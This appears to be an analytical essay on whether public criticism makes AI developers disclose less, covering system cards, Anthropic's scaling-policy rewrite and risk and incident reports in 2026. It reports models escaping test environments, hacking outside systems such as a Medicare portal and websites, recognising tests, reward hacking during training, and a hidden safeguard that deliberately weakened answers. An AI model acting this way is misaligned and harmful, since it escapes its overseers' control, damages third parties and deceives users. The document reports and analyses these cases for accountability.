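The most systematic record of what AI developers disclose also seems to show that they disclosed less in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer evaluates its model's risks before release and publishes the results at release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37.

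The researchers changed their method between the two years, however. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several others harder to meet. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four were in the bottom half. In 2024, every company scored had submitted a report on its own practices, but in 2025 some didn't, and the researchers had to gather the information on six companies themselves. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so part of the fall may have happened because fewer companies did so.

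Comparing individual companies avoids some of these problems. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new indicators applied to all six, so they can't easily explain why Meta lost so much more than Amazon. Meta published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret because the company didn't submit a report.

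Anthropic's small loss isn't evidence of how it reacted to the Opus 4 backlash. The researchers scored it on Claude 4, the family that includes Opus 4, and Anthropic had published the Claude 4 system card before the backlash began.

Most of the index isn't about safety either. Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. A company could therefore lose many points without removing any safety results from its system cards.

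In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic repeatedly says it is withholding facts about its training data because they are proprietary and it wants to protect its competitive advantages. It adds that naming its sources of licensed data would not necessarily make development more responsible. Its explanations don't mention critics, and trade secrets are a believable reason for withholding this kind of information.

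Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, the penalty for silence pushes them to disclose a moderate amount but no more. This explanation does not require critics to be punishing the most open companies.

### Longer cards in 2026

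The cards that Anthropic published in the spring of 2026 were about twice as long as the one for Opus 4. The Mythos Preview card, published in April, ran to 244 pages according to *Overview*, an online guide to the card. All Things How gives 232 pages for the Opus 4.7 card later that month, and Rentier Digital gives 244 for the Opus 4.8 card in May. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card even though it wasn't releasing the model generally, which it had never done before and would have been unlikely to do if criticism had deterred it from disclosing.

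Anthropic also took the unusual step of having Mythos Preview review the Opus 4.8 card with access to the company's Slack messages. This was not an independent audit, since Anthropic developed both models, but it gave critics one more thing to examine. Rentier Digital complains that almost nobody mentioned the review, so it seems to have brought Anthropic little praise or blame.

Length is a poor measure of candor, because extra pages can contain evidence, padding or both. But at least one critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, calls the card "particularly thorough and honest about its own limits", then argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify. For example, the critic thinks Anthropic underestimates how often the model realizes that it is being tested. Parts of this argument depend on findings that Anthropic had published,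 so a less candid card would have been harder to criticize.

### The hidden limit on Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Their shared system card was 319 pages long. Goldman (2026) describes in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* how one paragraph of the card set off a backlash within hours.

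Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity openly passed a user's request to a less powerful model. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that it handled requests about building advanced AI differently. If someone asked for help with the infrastructure for training large models, for example, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It wanted to avoid speeding up other developers that might have weaker safeguards.

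Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "anti-science", and some safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected. The critics' objections were fairly specific. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepts that Anthropic was entitled to impose the visible filters, but singles out the hidden one as the damaging part.

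Anthropic apologized the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible. The change list in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models shows that the company revised the description on June 11 to match. Fable 5 would now pass these requests to an older model, as it did with biology requests. Anthropic kept a section on welfare concerns about the original safeguard and labeled it as referring to the earlier version. The card no longer includes the original wording of the criticized passage, but Willison (2026) had quoted a long excerpt in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

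The criticism therefore improved Anthropic's conduct within two days, but it also gave the company a reason to regret disclosing the safeguard. Users would have struggled to detect one that affected so few requests, so Anthropic might have avoided the criticism by leaving one paragraph out of the system card. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes for One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* credits the company with being "upfront" in the card about what it was trying to do, but few of the angry responses did.

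Others thought Anthropic hadn't been open enough. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a long review of the card, Zvi Mowshowitz says burying the disclosure in the card was one of the things that damaged trust. He calls the quick reversal "A+ work" and considers the matter mostly solved, but expects some critics to stay angry anyway. If Anthropic expected that too, it would see less benefit in admitting and fixing its next mistake.

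### What Simula found

Later that month, while Anthropic had both models offline under a US government order, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, published a closer reading of the card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about *contamination*, which occurs when a model's training data includes the questions later used to test it. A contaminated model can score well by remembering the answers, so readers need these details to know how far to trust a score. Even so, in the cards Simula reviewed, Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google did about contamination and about how its models compared with others. A critic's view of Anthropic's disclosure could therefore depend on whether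 they compared it with Anthropic's earlier cards or with its competitors' cards.

The researchers also objected to how Anthropic presented bad results. The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included the finding, but Simula says it reported declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. This criticism is weaker for the models' poorer responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic mentioned in the card's opening summary. Simula also says Mythos 5 became worse at resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. But Anthropic reported its best result so far on one outside test of prompt injection, so Simula and Anthropic may be relying on different tests.

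Nobody seems to have criticized Anthropic's earlier contamination disclosures, so criticism is probably not why the company cut them. A more plausible reason is that it wanted to protect trade secrets, since a company has to describe its training data to explain what contaminated it.

### A much shorter card in September

On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Their *System Card* (2026) has about 210 pages, roughly a third fewer than the June card. The two cards' tables of contents show which sections account for the difference.

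| Chapter | Pages in June | Pages in September |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks covered by the scaling policy | 42 | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 12 | 14 |
| Harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias | 18 | 18 |
| Safety when acting as an agent | 11 | 13 |
| Alignment | 119 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 34 | 27 |
| Capabilities | 56 | 40 |

Nearly two thirds of the cut came from the alignment chapter, where Anthropic reports whether its models lie, cheat or evade control. This is the best evidence in the record that an AI developer became less forthcoming after criticism. The June card had separate sections on the UK institute's alignment tests, whether the model refuses to help with safety research, and whether it lies about its identity. The September card has no sections with those titles. It also lacks the "novel safeguards" section, which contained the criticized paragraph. It has no separate heading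 for whether the model could tell it was being tested, a topic that took up 14 pages in June.

A system card can drop a heading and still cover the topic. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September card, Anthropic still reported that the model sometimes knows it is being tested but doesn't mention it. A section on novel safeguards may also be missing because the company has used those safeguards before, and the UK institute's results may be missing because the institute didn't test the model.

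Anthropic also added damaging admissions in September. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it, an incident it rated as low severity and reported "for transparency". It admitted that about half of the environments it used to train the model to operate computers either rewarded some form of cheating or made it possible. A company trying to give its critics less to quote would probably have cut these admissions before cutting the section on identity.

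Other causes could explain the shorter card. Mythos 5.1 was an incremental update, so Anthropic had less new to report. It had published a risk report in August and could refer readers to that instead of repeating the analysis. It was also producing cards quickly, with four between early April and early June, so its staff may have had less time for each. Fear of the government is a weaker explanation, because Anthropic wrote slightly more about cybersecurity in September even though the authorities had cited national security when they forced the models offline in June.

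The next Fable system card suggests that criticism did not deter Anthropic from disclosing safety information. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the release to November 9, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card section by section. The card again included a section on the UK institute's tests, and it also covered escapes from test environments and cheating during training.

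One new topic matches a critic's request. Anthropic's September card listed seven blind spots in its automated tests, including the lack of impossible tasks, which can reveal whether a model will cheat or lie when it can't succeed. The reviewer of that card said this blind spot was the easiest to fix, and the November card has a section on impossible tasks. Anthropic had identified the problem itself and may already have been working on it, but it evidently didn't hide the blind spot in response to the criticism.

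### What so few cases can support

None of these developers stopped publishing cards after critics attacked the contents of one. That is evidence against the strongest version of the deterrence claim, but it comes mostly from Anthropic, which has made openness about safety part of its reputation. A developer that cares less about this reputation might have reacted to the Opus 4 headlines by dropping such tests from its next card. And since January 2026, California's disclosure law has limited how much large developers can reduce disclosure about the models it covers, so the 2026 cards are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if it were free to stay silent.

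The record also has no comparison group. Cards from OpenAI and Google over the same months could serve as a rough substitute, since neither company faced the June backlash. Simula compared the three developers' cards but didn't track how all three changed over the summer.

Goldman originally worried about how rivals would react, which is the hardest part to test. If a developer saw the Opus 4 headlines and decided not to publish a blackmail test, or not to run one, outsiders couldn't detect that by comparing cards or looking for a missing heading. OpenAI did publish some bad news, as Simula found declines in safety in the GPT-5.5 documentation comparable to those in Anthropic's card. Finding out whether OpenAI or anyone else withheld other results would require evidence from inside the companies, such as a draft card or an employee's account of what the company cut.

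## What happened when a scaling policy was treated as a promise

Critics judge a system card mainly by its evidence, but they can also judge a scaling policy by whether the developer keeps to it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Many readers accused the company of breaking a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that this kind of reaction discourages companies from setting ambitious policies. His argument is the closest thing to insider testimony for the deterrence claim, although it mostly concerns what developers promise to do rather than what they disclose.

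### What the old policy committed Anthropic to

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, which paired levels of dangerous capability with the protections each would require. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it was about to build a model that needed protections it didn't have. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

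Anthropic's scaling policy always included an exception to its commitments, which the company later widened. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, it could lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote, but Williams and Freund point out that it made all the commitments conditional in principle.

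The policy did change what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of protections because it could no longer make a good case that its newest model posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would have had weaker defenses against *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

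The next levels looked much harder to reach. Anthropic would probably have had to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought models might need such protection within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without a pause, potentially lasting years, or an equivalent slowdown.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic released version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. It kept the protections it already had and weakened its commitments to adopt stronger ones later.

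| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required protections aren't ready, subject to the exception | No general commitment to pause |
| Stronger protections for future models | Adopt them, but possibly lower them if rivals don't do the same | Recommend them to the whole industry, and adopt them if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Models that can automate AI research | Make a case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Recommend that every developer make a "strong argument" about the risks |
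| Safety goals | Protections required at each capability level | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Overall risk | No regular report covering all models | A risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic also changed when its rules on automated research apply. Previously, it would have had to make its safety case once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The threshold is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. A model could therefore replace junior researchers without triggering any special duty under this part of the policy.

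The roadmap covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and says missing them would reflect poorly on the company. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's protections that were more effective than its own and cost about the same.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause, but became more positive as they studied it. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. They also value the risk reports, especially for covering some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that if a company reported unacceptable risk but carried on anyway, the report would not alarm people as a pause would.

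### Karnofsky's testimony

Karnofsky knows the policy's history well but is not a neutral witness. In 2023 he helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite a month later. He is also married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

On the day Anthropic released version 3.0, Karnofsky published a defense of it. He had always thought of the first policy as a draft to improve on, and was frustrated that many people saw any loosening as inherently dishonorable. If he had seen revisions that way in 2023, he wrote, he would have pushed for a very different and "far less ambitious" design. He also thinks it is bad to make people afraid to admit mistakes or change things that aren't working, and that this is happening to some extent with scaling policies.

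Karnofsky argues that people who expect blame for every retreat will promise less to begin with. How much the public loses depends on whether the developer would have kept the more ambitious promise. If so, the public loses a useful statement of the developer's plans and some pressure to carry them out. If the developer would have abandoned the promise once it became hard to keep, the public is spared some false reassurance. Karnofsky doubts that any frontier developer would pause for long because of a policy like this, so his own view implies that much of the lost ambition would have been in promises that developers later abandoned.

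He also says that under the old policy he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell below the thresholds or that protections were on track. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, a large sacrifice with, in his view, little public benefit. He doesn't think the pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions.

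Such pressure is most dangerous when the evidence is unclear, as it was for biological weapons. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its protections, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomized trial. Staff could honestly argue for either conclusion from such evidence, and the consequences of a pause could influence which one they reached.

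Critics are only partly responsible for this pressure. Anthropic's own commitment to pause penalized it for reporting bad news. But the prospect of blame gave that commitment its force, because if nobody had minded the company breaking its word, it could have declared the threshold crossed and carried on. Karnofsky expects Anthropic to find it easier to be honest in its risk reports now that admitting a danger has less drastic consequences. The drawback is that such an admission now obliges the company to do much less.

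The lost ambition and the pressure on assessments are different from reduced disclosure, and Karnofsky doesn't describe Anthropic withholding anything because of critics. Version 3.0 committed the company to more regular reporting, which gives critics more to examine. But readers did lose some information about its intentions. They can see what protections Anthropic thinks the industry needs, but they no longer know when the company would stop if it lacked those protections.

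Karnofsky comes closest to describing deterred disclosure when he explains why Anthropic didn't commit to outside review of all its risk reports. A reviewer with access to confidential information could criticize the company publicly with great authority, and Anthropic would struggle to answer unreasonable criticism without revealing secrets. The company therefore committed to outside reviews only for far more capable models. Karnofsky also cites a shortage of reviewers without ties to the company and a lack of time to work out a better threshold. The fear of unfair criticism seems to have limited Anthropic's commitments more than its actions, since it was already arranging a review of its current report.

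### Why critics wanted the promise to cost something

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, agreed that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considered unworkable. But he said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it was later tempted to abandon it. He thought Anthropic had benefited greatly from this impression, which made working there more acceptable to people worried about AI and quieted some of its critics, so he believed it should face consequences for breaking its word.

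Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, similarly complained that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Other critics said people had made career decisions because of the pause commitment.

Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what, and that his own writing on such policies had always allowed for exceptions. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent in their conversations, but said other employees had not. Karnofsky's colleague Drake Thomas largely conceded this. He wrote that much of the first policy's text, and many employees' statements about it, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism.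 Thomas admitted to being one of those employees, so his concession is stronger evidence than most of the testimony because it went against his own interests as well as the company's. However, he disputed the charge about regulation, saying the early commitments were meant to show that such rules could work and so make laws more likely.

A simple example shows what each side has right. Suppose a developer that promises to pause gains trust worth 10, which brings recruits, investors and goodwill. One developer has a 10% chance of breaking the promise and another has an 80% chance. Each subtracts its expected loss from breaking the promise from the 10.

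| Cost of breaking the promise | Net gain to the developer with a 10% chance | Net gain to the developer with an 80% chance | Who promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Both |
| 20 | 8 | −6 | Only the more reliable developer |
| 110 | −1 | −78 | Neither |

If there is no penalty for breaking a promise, both developers make it, and readers can't tell which one to trust. A moderate penalty makes the promise informative, because only the developer that will probably keep it is willing to make it. If the penalty is very high, even the more reliable developer stays quiet. Karnofsky fears that critics are making the penalty too high, while Habryka thinks Anthropic wants to keep the trust and face almost no penalty.

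Karnofsky proposes that critics judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is either bad or fine. That would spare a developer that had made an honest mistake. But the developer knows much more than its critics about whether a revision is justified, and it will usually believe that its own revisions are. Habryka answered that if Anthropic can change a commitment whenever its leaders think it should, it hasn't committed to anything.

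Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He still thought the company should face consequences, because its reversal made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He noted that Karnofsky was treating public anger as a reason to make fewer commitments, although only the prospect of that anger had made the commitments worth anything.

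Others thought the company had given up little of value. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. Khlaaf thinks Anthropic's policies had always focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm that existing chatbots do.

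The argument about promises also drew attention away from the new documents. Thomas urged people to criticize the roadmap's vagueness and the risk reports' methods. He said he could name three serious problems with the policy but expected nobody to raise them on social media. Anthropic could have learned more from such criticism, and its managers would have found it harder to dismiss as a grudge about the past.

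### Competition explains the rewrite better

Criticism of version 3.0 can't have caused it, since Karnofsky had been working toward it for a year. Critics more likely delayed it. Karnofsky called the process long and effortful, wished the change had come much faster, and hoped future revisions would meet somewhat less resistance. Anthropic may therefore have kept the old commitments for months after some people inside the company wanted to drop them, because it expected a backlash.

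Anthropic's stated reason was competition. It argued that if it slowed down to add protections and its rivals didn't, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said at the time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky preferred to say that the company was learning from design flaws, but the main flaw he described was that the policy could force Anthropic to stop while its rivals kept going.

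The changes fit this explanation. Anthropic kept the protections it had already paid for and dropped commitments that might have slowed it down later. A company mainly trying to avoid criticism would hardly have started publishing regular assessments of its own dangers while removing its best-known promise, which was bound to cause an outcry.

Even some of Anthropic's harshest critics blamed competition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies more reason to loosen them further. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a wider retreat, including by companies that once broadly prohibited military work and have since sought it. Critics had not been punishing companies for refusing military work, so new business is a likelier motive.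 But rivals that loosened their policies after February may also have been following Anthropic's example, as Williams and Freund had feared.

California's fines for breaking a scaling policy may also have had some influence, since they discourage developers from including ambitious goals. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting its legal obligations. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the framework among his complaints about the company, saying it was weaker than the main policy and contained nothing binding on models the company uses internally.

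Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin publicly. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the rewritten policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, but admitted that the company could have handled some other items on the list better. He also listed decisions that he said the company had made for safety even though they cost it money, such as supporting California's disclosure law and blocking many requests about biology.

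Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day", and called Calvin's comments constructive. His remarks suggest that criticism isn't driving Anthropic into silence, but they are weak evidence of how it decides what to publish, because a chief executive preparing to sell shares to the public has good reason to be gracious to critics.

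### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself, after warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public.

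*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the organizers' three charges: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning everyone else about it, that it has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers say the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is unfair to the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced publicly and Karnofsky defended at length.

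The signers had little in common apart from opposing Anthropic. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Max Tegmark, who has long warned about advanced AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. By November 24 there were more than 1,000 signatures, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

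Some signers have business interests in AI. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes openly available models. But most of the prominent signers are academics, writers and campaigners, so commercial rivalry explains little of the statement's support.

Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) challenges what its organizers see as a gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct. They acknowledge on the statement's website that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build self-improving AI, but say that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". This resembles the activists' choice of BP, rather than Exxon, for their greenwashing award. At least for promises and advertising, it supports the first part of the deterrence claim, that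 a company that presents itself as responsible can attract criticism its rivals avoid. However, Anthropic's share sale was major news that week, which also made the company an obvious target.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's split with the AI safety community. A company spokesperson defended Anthropic's approach in general terms, repeating its "race to the top" argument and saying that it remained true to its vision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

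The statement had no obvious effect on the share sale. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day, the most any company had raised by going public. Its market value later fell, but that could have had other causes. Any effect on recruitment or customers would take longer to appear.

A rival that wanted to avoid a similar statement would have good reason to make fewer safety promises and stop advertising itself as the careful company. It would have much less reason to cut its system cards or risk reports, because the signers attacked Anthropic for its conduct, lobbying and broken commitments, not for publishing evidence of danger.

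## What happened after developers published risk and incident reports

Risk reports and incident reports can hurt the developers that publish them more than any other safety document can, because they contain estimates of catastrophic risk and admissions of real failures. If criticism makes AI developers disclose less, the effect should be strongest for these reports.

Readers may be angry about the event itself, such as an agent breaking into a government website, or about how long the developer took to report it. They may also punish the developer for publishing, by treating it worse than a competitor that hid something similar. Only this last reaction penalizes disclosure itself. Readers would be angry about the event however they learned of it, though a developer that expects nobody to find out can avoid that anger by keeping quiet. Anger about a delay gives developers that plan to report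 a reason to do so sooner.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, the nonprofit that helped develop scaling policies, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 and saw material that the public didn't. The first two reviews seem to have led to revisions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a second version that Anthropic sent it on March 3. METR expected the public report to be updated to match the second version.

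METR next reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models automating research and development. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support that claim. When METR published the review in May, it again expected Anthropic to update the public version, and said it would publish another review if the update contained any surprises.

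Anthropic's next full risk report, in August, ran to 186 pages. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for voluntarily disclosing alarming facts. One was that it had run agents without monitoring while they had access to sensitive resources. Another was that its training had put pressure on models' written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its actual thinking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on the limits of its argument about misalignment, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

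On October 20, METR published a review of that argument, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

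Some of their evidence came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A critic who had read only the public report would have judged the monitoring too generously.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept all their conclusions. A company determined to avoid embarrassment could have blocked publication, although METR might then have refused to work with it again.

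### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's most important change came five days before the October review. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had hacked in July.

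The announcement went much further than Anthropic had been willing to go in February, when Karnofsky cited the risk of unfair criticism from reviewers with confidential access. Criticism in METR's earlier reviews may have contributed to the change. But Anthropic had already promised stronger outside assessment in September, after a summer of incidents, and had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It is therefore unclear whether the announcement was a response to METR, and it didn't fix the weaknesses METR was about to describe.

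METR published its first results from the new access on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then, which was awkward for the company.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions existed, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

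Protecting trade secrets explains the redactions better than fear of critics does. A company that was mainly afraid of critics would have tried to remove the damaging conclusion about the threshold before the technical evidence behind it, and Anthropic had just given METR more access. Outsiders can't check whether every redaction was necessary, and they have to trust METR's judgment on questions they could have argued about for themselves if Anthropic had published the evidence.

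It will be easier to judge how the October review affected Anthropic's own writing when the company publishes its next regular risk report, due by February 2027 on its schedule. The report should contain less about monitoring and its failures if criticism deters disclosure, or better evidence on the points METR found inadequate if criticism improves it.

### The wiki that OpenAI didn't mention

The best evidence that criticism made an AI developer withhold information is an incident that OpenAI initially left out of its reports. In July 2026, while OpenAI was being criticized for the Hugging Face hack, it announced a review of how its agents had escaped their testing environment. It then learned that its agents had posted on the German wiki, but said nothing about the posts until Reuters reported them in September.

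Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* gives two explanations for why OpenAI didn't disclose the incident. OpenAI said it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Reuters reported that the company had learned of the problem weeks earlier and kept it quiet while facing criticism over the Hugging Face breach. Both could be true, since a company facing criticism might easily convince itself that another embarrassing case would tell people nothing new.

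Even if Reuters is right, people were angry mainly because OpenAI's models had hacked another company, not because OpenAI had been open about it. Critics could hardly have avoided this kind of deterrence without excusing the hack. Reuters also described what else was happening when OpenAI kept quiet, which is weaker evidence that fear of critics was the reason than a document or a named employee's statement confirming it.

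Silence then backfired, as outsiders made more discoveries within days (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports ten further sites, citing a Reuters report that drew on six independent investigators, and compares the agents' activity to spam rather than hacking. OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing incidents and, according to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*, called for more transparency across the industry. It introduced its disclosure framework later that month.

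A developer deciding whether to conceal an incident has to consider its chances of getting caught. Suppose admitting the incident does 2 units of damage through bad press, while being caught hiding it does 10. Concealment then does less expected damage only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. Anyone could have found the agents' posts on the wiki, so exposure was always likely. But in September OpenAI published the notes that one of its models wrote to itself in training. A company that disclosed only what it expected others to find would have kept those notes secret.

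### One company's disclosure led to another's

OpenAI's account of the July hack also prompted its competitor Anthropic to look for similar problems that month, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It later used details OpenAI had published to build simulated tests for its own models, and thanked OpenAI for sharing them.

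Anthropic found a fourth incident because it was preparing for outside scrutiny. It had searched about 141,000 test transcripts before its July report. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed. One of them recorded the fourth incident, which happened in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company notified everyone affected, expanded its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and found no other case as serious.

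Anthropic published all this on September 9, while OpenAI was facing heavy criticism over the wiki. Anthropic also released a transcript so that others could build on its analysis. If seeing a competitor criticized had made Anthropic more secretive, it might have left out the January incident. The wiki story might have made Anthropic fear exposure more than criticism, but Anthropic had begun its investigation well before the story broke.

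### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government says the agent accessed no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government released in November.

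The breach happened on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told Australia on September 10, about four weeks later, in an email to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency that runs Medicare didn't notice the email until the next afternoon and took until September 15 to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

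The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on September 24 after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Albanese was extremely concerned about the breach, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, and called the way it had done so unacceptable. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the data as "not particularly sensitive" but saw the breach as a warning about AI "being developed without safeguards".

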